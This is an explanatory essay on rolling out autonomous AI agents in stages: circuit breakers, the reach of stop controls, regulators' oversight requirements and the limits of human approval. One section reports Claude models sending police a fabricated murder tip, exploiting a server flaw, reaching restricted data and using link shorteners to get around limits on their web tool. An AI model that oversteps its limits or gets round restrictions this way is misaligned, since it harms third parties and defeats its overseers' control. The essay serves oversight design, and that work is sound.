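Automatic demotion can cause problems in an emergency. Failures across a whole network are most likely to spike during a major outage. If a breaker returns everything to level 0 then, engineers have to fix hundreds of incidents by hand, after months in which the agent has done most of the routine repairs. A company with such a breaker needs enough people on call to handle those incidents, and they need to practise doing so.

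How well a breaker works depends on how quickly someone notices the failures. Suppose the storage company demotes the agent if someone finds mistakes on at least five disks in a batch of 100. At 50 disks a night, a batch takes two nights. The figures below assume that mistakes are independent and that each has the same chance of being noticed before the batch closes.

| Agent's true error rate | Share of mistakes noticed in time | Chance that the breaker trips on a given batch |
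|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 100% | 98% |
| 10% | 50% | 56% |
| 10% | 13.6% | about 1% |

With full reporting, this breaker would trip falsely less than once a year and almost always catch a bad agent within two nights. If the company noticed mistakes only as often as Anthropic's paid testers caught dangerous commands, the breaker would hardly ever trip.

The company can add breakers that don't depend on anyone noticing a mistake. If the agent usually finds 50 disks a night and one night finds 600, something has probably gone wrong with the inventory, and the harness can stop the run before the agent touches anything. It could do the same if the list includes disks from a department that has never appeared before.

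### What a stop control must reach

An agent's work is spread over several places, so a "stop" control may reach only some of them, even though the engineer who presses it expects the agent to stop everything.

Pausing a scheduled task prevents future runs but may not stop the current one, because each run is a separate session. The engineer should also check that the current run has ended. A settings change may also leave running sessions unaffected. Before version 2.1.251 of Claude Code, a session already in auto mode stayed in it until the session ended, even if an administrator turned the mode off. Sessions now leave auto mode when the new setting reaches them.

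Disabling the agent's login disarms every process that uses it, including ones the engineer doesn't know about. This is harder when the agent works under a person's own accounts. A cloud task in Claude Code acts as the user who created it, so its commits carry her GitHub name and its Slack messages come from her. Disabling those accounts would stop her work as well. Colleagues also can't tell that an agent wrote the messages, which makes mistakes harder to trace. Giving the agent a separate login solves both problems.

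When a company stops an agent, the agent's queue may still hold requests waiting for approval and missed runs waiting for a computer to wake up. The stop has to cancel them, not just pause them. If the company stops the agent on Friday because its list is wrong, nobody should be able to approve an item from that list on Monday.

**Sub-agents and copies.** An agent may have handed work to helpers or scheduled more work for later. OpenAI's examples for Codex include an instruction to create a new automation at the end of a job, and stopping the first automation wouldn't necessarily stop the second. In Claude's desktop app, by contrast, a task can change its own schedule or instructions only if the user starts it by hand and approves each change. ChatGPT users can share a scheduled task by sending a link. If the sender later deletes the link, existing copies keep running in the recipients' accounts,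 and only the recipients can stop them.

Auto mode checks a helper's work before its report goes back to the main agent. If the check finds a problem, the main agent still gets the report, with a security warning attached. That may be enough when a user is following along. At night, the warning goes only to another model, so a company might prefer to end the run.

The storage company should test its stop control before it needs it. An engineer could set the agent to quarantine a hundred worthless disks, press "stop" after twenty, then check that the process has ended, the cloud provider rejects the agent's login, no requests are waiting, and nothing starts at two the next morning. If the twenty-first disk is half quarantined, she also learns what she may have to clean up after a sudden stop.

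### What stopping cannot undo

Stopping an agent prevents its next action but doesn't undo earlier ones. A deleted disk without a backup stays deleted, and the agent can't take back an email that a colleague has read. If the agent has sent a password to an outside website, the company has to change the password. Some effects also keep spreading, since merged code goes on running and other people may have built on it.

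Stopping an agent at a bad moment can make things worse. If a network agent has taken a device out of service for repair, stopping it then leaves the network with less spare capacity. An agent should therefore have safe stopping points and keep a record of its actions so that someone can finish or reverse the job. Malik's system saves the old configuration for this purpose, and the storage company's quarantine does something similar for disks. Neither method can take back something the agent has sent to an outsider.

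### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The model was taking part in an automated test at Anthropic that required it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One of the pages was about the murder and had a form for tips.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the tip, in which the model claimed to recall a person "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description. The model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms.

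The police website marked the tip as spam, and no investigator received it. The police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police called the 81-day delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable.

Two days later, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), a report on this and similar cases. It describes Claude models that exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in their own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judges that the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

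Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's name for most of this behaviour, "persistence", which means that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. This is a problem for the rule of continuing by a safer route, because the rule relies on the agent to tell a safer method from a way around the restriction, and Claude failed to do that in these cases. Anthropic is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. Until that works, a company should probably let an agent look for another route only when its first method failed for technical reasons, and have it stop when someone or something has refused permission.

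The false tip seems to be a different kind of failure, because nothing had blocked the model. It did something that wasn't on its list of prohibited actions. The safeguards in a staged rollout would have dealt with it very differently.

| Safeguard | Would it have caught the false tip? |
|---|---|
| Replay on saved copies of web pages | Yes. The form would have led nowhere |
| Read-only web access | Yes, if software outside the model blocked all form submissions |
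| Dry run | Yes. The tip would have been only a preview |
| A person who approves each submission | Probably on the first few pages, less surely on the hundredth |
| Consent that lists permitted actions | Yes, if software enforced the list. Few people would have listed tips to the police |
| Automated reviewer | Uncertain. The instructions didn't prohibit forms, but the text was plainly invented |
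| A record of clean runs | No. The run would probably have counted as a success |
| Circuit breaker | No. Nobody reported a failure |
| Stop control | No. The tip had already gone |
| Daily review of everything sent to outside websites | Only afterwards, but within a day instead of 81 |

The safeguards of the disarmed stage would have worked best, and they also take the least effort. The test was meant to show how a model handles web pages, and saved copies of most pages would have shown that nearly as well. The later safeguards fail because they depend on someone noticing that something has gone wrong. Unusual data transfers exposed the UK AI Security Institute's agents that month, but one short message in a web form produces no such signal.

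An agent that visits random pages should also have had a list of permitted actions instead of prohibited ones. Nobody can list everything a model shouldn't do on the internet. The permitted actions, such as reading pages and following links, would have made a short list that software could enforce.

Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it has confirmed that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. In a staged rollout, this amounts to demoting every model in those tests, and people ordered it about twelve weeks after the tip. Tests without the live internet will be less realistic. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that the cut applies to internal evaluations, but that the unintended actions also happened during ordinary internal use. An agent doing ordinary work may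 need the live web, so Anthropic can't rely on saved pages there. It needs to limit what the agent can submit and have someone read what it has sent.

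## What principles of human oversight ask of a staged rollout

Engineers have practical reasons to disarm an agent, watch it work and give it more autonomy gradually. Governments and security agencies now recommend much the same sequence because they want people to stay in control of agents. OpenAI published an early statement of this approach in 2023, when Shavit and colleagues proposed practices for governing agentic systems. The newer documents also recommend a gradual rollout, but they differ on where it should end.

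### The cyber agencies' ceiling

In May 2026, six agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States issued joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. They recommend giving agents more access and autonomy in phases, and using continuous evaluation to decide when to expand or reduce an agent's freedom. One reason is that operators need time to learn an agent's limitations, so the early stages train the operators as well as test the agent.

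The agencies want a person to approve any high-impact action before it happens, and their examples of serious errors include system resets and the deletion of critical records. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. An uncertain agent should stop and refer the matter to a person.

The agencies also say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. This fits awkwardly with their advice on high-impact actions, since an agent confined to low-risk work should rarely propose one. Perhaps they mean approval to catch a dangerous action that comes up during a harmless job. Quarantining unused disks is probably low-risk, but permanently deleting a department's only copy of its records is not, so a company that followed this guidance would not give the storage agent that job, however well it had performed.

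In one of the agencies' hypothetical scenarios, an agent that installs software patches can write to the whole file system. An insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. The agencies would require a person to review every request to delete logs before the agent could carry it out.

They also suggest reducing or eliminating the repetitive process itself, which is easy to overlook when planning a rollout. If the storage company's engineers had to decide what happens to a disk when they shut down its server, there might be no nightly pile of unused disks and no need for an agent.

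### Singapore's checkpoints and phased rollouts

IMDA, whose framework for agents reached version 1.5 in May 2026, accepts that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow becomes impractical at scale. It advises organisations to require approval at significant checkpoints: high-stakes or irreversible actions, and unusual behaviour such as opening a database outside the agent's job. Users can add their own checkpoints. If the human supervisors can't be reached, the system should deny the action.

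IMDA counts sending a message as irreversible, along with permanent deletion and payment. Taken literally, this would require the storage agent to get approval before it emailed a department about a disk. A company could reasonably have someone approve a fixed wording and a list of recipients once, and require individual approval for anything else.

Under the framework, organisations should also audit their reviewers by tracking how often they override the agent and how quickly they respond, and by looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from everyone else's. For high-risk actions, organisations can require reviewers to give a written justification before they approve or reject.

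According to IMDA, a gradual rollout can widen the group of users, the set of tools or the range of systems an agent can reach. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, used all three for its coding assistants. It began in October 2025 with its own employees, on non-critical systems with less sensitive data, and blocked connections to outside tools. Meanwhile, it built central logging and a controlled way to reach approved tools, and had testers attack these safeguards. The second phase extends the assistants to developers in other agencies, then to contractors. GovTech also lets users run some commands in a sandbox without approval, to reduce the load on approvers. IMDA gives no failure rates for either phase, so the case is evidence that a large organisation can stage a rollout this way, but not that doing so prevented harm.

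MSD, a pharmaceutical company with 75,000 employees, sorts its agents into five levels of agency. Agents at the lower levels get a quick review, while those at the higher levels go through technical review and testing. MSD is building software that enforces its policies while agents run, and won't enable the higher levels of autonomy until that software is in place. This order is sensible because agents given more autonomy first would run without those controls until the software was ready.

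Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, reads files without asking. Approval to edit files lasts for one session, but approval for a shell command can be permanent for a project, even though a shell command can usually do more damage. Tencent partly compensates by having CodeBuddy monitor for suspicious commands and ask again when one resembles a command the user has already allowed.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

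The agencies and IMDA only advise. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is law, but its obligations don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), obligations for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 if the system is standalone and on 2 August 2028 if it is inside a product. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, says the new schedule covers the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which include Article 14.

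The article applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The storage agent almost certainly isn't one, but an agent that shortlists job applicants may well be. X0PA, a recruitment software company among IMDA's case studies, leaves both shortlisting and final selection to people. It also trains recruiters to notice when its agents may have misjudged an applicant, for example one with an unusual career path.

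As the article stood before the July amendments, providers had to design high-risk systems so that people could oversee them effectively during use, according to INNOQ's *Article 14*. The official version, the European Commission's *Article 14*, says overseers must be able to interpret the system's output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and interrupt the system with a stop button or similar control. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. A separate article, summarised in the compliance guide *EU AI Act human oversight*, requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

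This wording doesn't describe stages, but it creates a difficulty for the last one, when the agent acts alone. An agent that works overnight is in use while its overseers are asleep. A provider could argue that the law requires only that people be able to oversee the system, not that someone watch it every minute. That argument is plausible if someone can reverse the night's work the next day, but it is much weaker for a recruitment agent that emails rejections overnight.

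### The argument from oversight to staging

The reasoning behind these documents runs roughly as follows:

1. People must be able to understand a system that acts for them, and to stop it.
2. When an agent runs alone, nobody can stop it in time.
3. An agent should therefore run alone only after it has shown that it rarely needs stopping, and after someone entitled to take the risk has agreed.
4. No agent can show this on its first day, so it has to gain its freedom in stages.

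The opening premise is too strong. Companies run nightly scripts that delete old files while nobody is awake to stop them, and people accept this because an engineer can read a script beforehand and work out what it will do. An agent chooses its own steps, so reading its instructions isn't enough to predict its actions. People need to be able to predict what a system will do or stop it, so the storage company should ask whether it needs an agent at all. The more exactly it defines which disks the agent may delete, the closer the job comes to a script, and IMDA also notes that fixed workflows suit some jobs better.

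Whether anyone can stop an agent "in time" depends more on the action than on whether someone is watching. If the storage agent quarantines a disk for thirty days, an engineer who reads the log at nine the next morning can still intervene. If the agent can permanently delete fifty disks in ten seconds, even an engineer watching the screen is probably too late. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners acknowledge that agents can outpace the people who monitor them. People have more time to intervene when an action waits for approval or can be undone.

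The third step requires both evidence that the agent is reliable and permission for it to act. A reliable agent still needs permission because it may be very good at something its owner never wanted. Without evidence, whoever gives permission is gambling on how the agent will behave. No record can rule out rare and permanent losses within a reasonable time, so the argument supports requiring a person's approval indefinitely where such losses are possible.

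Instead of using stages, a company could have an outside examiner test the agent thoroughly once and certify it for unsupervised work. This would be quicker, but agents may behave differently under evaluation, as the agencies also warn. The company's own staff would also learn nothing from the examination about how the agent fails. This is perhaps the better reason for stages, because the staff will have to notice when something goes wrong.

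### When people cannot do the overseeing

A rollout that depends on human oversight has little value if people can't provide it. Jarmak reports that Green (2022) compared 41 government policies on human oversight with research on how people work with computers, and concluded that people generally could not perform the functions the policies gave them. Anthropic's experiment supports this conclusion, since its paid testers let most dangerous commands through.

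Some supervision of agents is easier than the oversight in the government policies Green studied. Jarmak notes that a person reviewing code can see the exact change, run tests, look up the history and delay the merge. An official who checks an automated decision on someone's benefits may be unable to do any of these things.

One reply is to ask people less often. Jarmak describes an experiment by Kale and colleagues (2025) in which people reviewed either everything or only the cases that an automated monitor had flagged. With false alarms held to 1%, reviewing only the flagged cases improved detection by about 15%. The agents in that study were misbehaving covertly, so the figure may not apply to ordinary mistakes. A 1% false alarm rate also means 10,000 false alarms in a million harmless actions. Still, a staged rollout can use the same idea by having people decide on the agent's scope,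 promotions and irreversible actions instead of on every step.

The weakness of this reply is that promoting an agent is also a form of oversight, possibly a harder one than approving a single action. The head of the web team has to judge whether hundreds of outcomes justify letting the agent work alone. On Green's view, as Jarmak reports it, the institution has to prove that she can make this judgment. The storage company could show her two records, one sound and one with a planted flaw, such as the same forty disks counted on thirty nights. Her approval adds no oversight if she would promote the agent on either record.

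Time pressure can also impair a good reviewer's judgement. According to Jarmak, Rosbach and colleagues (2024) found that it made pathologists' errors from over-reliance on AI more severe, though not more frequent. Software may be different, but a manager deciding whether to promote an agent with a budget deadline an hour away is under similar pressure.

### Approval as a way to shift blame

A formal approval can shift blame to a person without giving that person any control. Staging may make this worse, since a named person approves every promotion. If the storage agent destroys the accountants' files, the company can blame the head of the web team, who signed the approval form in March.

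Jarmak draws on Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2023), who hold that responsibility should match a person's ability and authority to control the outcome. When the two don't match, Jarmak sees two honest remedies. The company can give the person the missing authority, access, tools and time, or move the responsibility to whoever already has them.

The head of the web team has some real control if she can disable the agent's login. The company should test this from her own account, as Jarmak advises, because an administrator's demonstration shows only that the administrator can do it. She has no control over a new model that the vendor installs, so whoever decides to accept such updates should answer for their effects.

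People may also disagree about who is in charge and not notice. Suryana and colleagues (2025) interviewed 103 users of Tesla's partially automated driving features and found gaps between what users expected and what the cars did. Jarmak suggests similar interviews about agents. The storage company could ask the engineers, the head of the web team and the accountants the same two questions: who can stop the agent tonight, and what does the agent do after a refusal? If they give three different answers, the form from March doesn't describe how the company works.

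These replies answer the objection only for companies that act on them. A company that wants someone to blame can still meet the formal requirements of every stage. The best protection is to ask, before each person signs, what they could still change afterwards. If they could change nothing, the company should sign for the decision itself.

### Whether the stages have to end in full autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, because risk grows with autonomy. Someone who holds this view may see a staged rollout as just a gradual route to full autonomy. A sequence of levels makes the top one look like the natural goal, and each safe step becomes a reason to take the next.

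Shipped systems give this worry some support. Dayos does not let its agent make security changes, but plans to reconsider as safeguards improve. Stability Solutions, another company in IMDA's framework, has employees read every outside message before its public-facing agent receives it, and expects this control to become unnecessary. Anthropic calls the gap between the autonomy its models can handle and what people give them a "deployment overhang", a phrase that makes human caution sound like unused capacity.

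The usual reply is that a rollout can stop at any stage. Azure SRE Agent can never run delete commands, and the storage company can require an engineer to empty the quarantine for as long as the agent exists. An agent that runs alone every night may also be far from fully autonomous if it has a narrow login, a fixed list of permitted actions and a working stop control.

That defence works well for particular rollouts but less well for the practice in general. Competitors and vendors put pressure on companies to take the next step, and a new manager can drop a limit that the previous one set. The objection is strongest against schemes with no fixed final stage, such as those in which the agent eventually revises its own procedures. A company can partly answer it by writing down the highest permitted stage before the trial begins, and by requiring a separate decision to raise it from someone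 who doesn't benefit from the savings. This wouldn't satisfy people who want a ban on developing such agents, because a company's internal limit has no effect on what others build.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues (2024), whose framework Jarmak describes, name four conditions a human overseer has to meet. *Causal power* means she can stop or change the action. *Epistemic access* means she can get the evidence she needs before the action takes effect. *Self-control* means she can use her own judgement, without a forced default or a queue she can't keep up with. *Fitting intentions* means she intends to oversee and is prepared for the job. Jarmak notes that the framework has not been empirically validated, so it works better as a checklist than as a pass-or-fail test.

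The table applies the conditions to the engineer who oversees the storage agent. The ratings are judgements based on how each stage works, and another company might deserve different ones.

| Stage | Causal power | Access to evidence | Self-control | Fitting intentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disarmed, with a list each morning | Full. Nothing happens unless she acts | Good on the choice of disks, none on the effects of deletion | Good. Nothing is waiting for her | Doubtful. The list has no consequences, so she may stop reading it |
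| Attended, with a prompt for each deletion | Full, if a refusal really blocks the action | Depends on what the prompt shows | Poor by the fiftieth prompt | Mixed. She has other work to finish |
| Attended, with one approval for the whole list | Full over the list, partial once deletion starts | Good on the list, poor on later surprises | Better, with one decision to make | Good while the lists still vary |
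| Automated reviewer, with her in charge of its policy | Over the rules, not over each action | Mostly from logs, after the event | Good. She can write the policy without hurry | Good only if the policy is part of her job |
| Alone at night, quarantine only | Delayed, but real for thirty days | Good by morning, except for disks that people rarely open | Good | Depends on whether anyone has the job of reading the log |
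| Alone at night, permanent deletion | None once a disk has gone | Too late to matter | Nothing left to decide | Cannot make up for the lack of power |

An engineer has more self-control when overseeing an agent that quarantines disks alone at night than one that interrupts forty times an afternoon, and can still change the outcome for a month. A company that measures oversight by hours spent watching may therefore choose the worse arrangement.

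Meeting some of the conditions also doesn't make up for missing causal power. An engineer with perfect evidence and excellent intentions still can't oversee a deletion that has already happened, because she has no way to affect it. The other three conditions can only help her report the incident more accurately.

The disarmed stage has the reverse problem, because the engineer has complete power but little reason to use it. The company could end up with a month of lists that nobody checked. Decoy disks would help here too, as would a rule that only lists with a reviewer's marks can be used to justify promoting the agent.

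### The dispute over mandatory approval

In February 2026, Anthropic argued against making people approve every action. Three months later, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners called for human approval, but only for actions that have a high impact or where a mistake would have serious consequences. The two positions therefore overlap more than they first appear to.

Such requests might be rare. In Anthropic's sample of almost a million tool calls from its public API, through which other companies use its models, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. If agents had to ask only before irreversible actions, a typical agent would ask about eight times in every thousand actions, and few people would tire of that. But Claude classified the calls from limited context, and some high-impact actions are reversible, so the true number of requests could be higher. The storage agent is also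 far from typical. If it deleted disks directly, almost all of its important actions would need approval, and the company would have to combine the requests into one list.

One difference between the agencies and Anthropic is what they count as oversight of a dangerous action. The agencies want a person to approve it beforehand, while Anthropic would accept any method that lets people monitor the agent and intervene. The agencies' rule is better for a deletion without a backup, because intervening afterwards achieves nothing. Anthropic's is better for an action that someone can undo, since an approval prompt may add little besides delay.

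The agencies and Anthropic also disagree about the role of automated reviewers. The agencies recommend having agents check one another, and would accept this for moderate-stakes actions. For high-stakes actions, they want both the agents' agreement and a person's approval. Anthropic also favours having a person review high-stakes changes to live systems, but leaves the choice to the user.

The two sides disagree most about how much freedom agents should have now. Anthropic believes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. The agencies tell organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, to keep them on low-risk work, and to put reversibility ahead of efficiency until standards mature. The two sides are partly describing different settings, as Anthropic's evidence on supervision comes mostly from programming, while the agencies write for governments and critical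 infrastructure. Anthropic accepts that the shift away from approving each action may be slower in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

The agencies are no more neutral than Anthropic, because they answer for security failures but not for useful work left undone. They also offer no data showing that human approval works better than the alternatives. Anthropic does offer data, but some of it should worry a regulator. On its API, people had some involvement in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks but only 67% for complex ones. Complex work isn't always dangerous, and step-by-step approval is harder when there are many steps, but the drop doesn't clearly show that people are directing their attention well.

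Anthropic's standard is stricter than it first appears for an agent that runs unattended, because an engineer who is asleep cannot intervene. The storage agent may act alone at night only if an engineer can still correct its mistakes in the morning, so it may quarantine disks but not destroy them. The agencies' rule leads to the same policy.

A regulator could therefore require a result and leave the method open. An operator would have to show, by actually refusing an action and stopping the agent, that a named person can prevent each irreversible action and reverse the others before they do lasting harm. Some operators would use approval prompts, and others would use quarantines or delays. If the regulator sent a few decoy requests that ought to be refused, a prompt that people click through without reading would fail the test.
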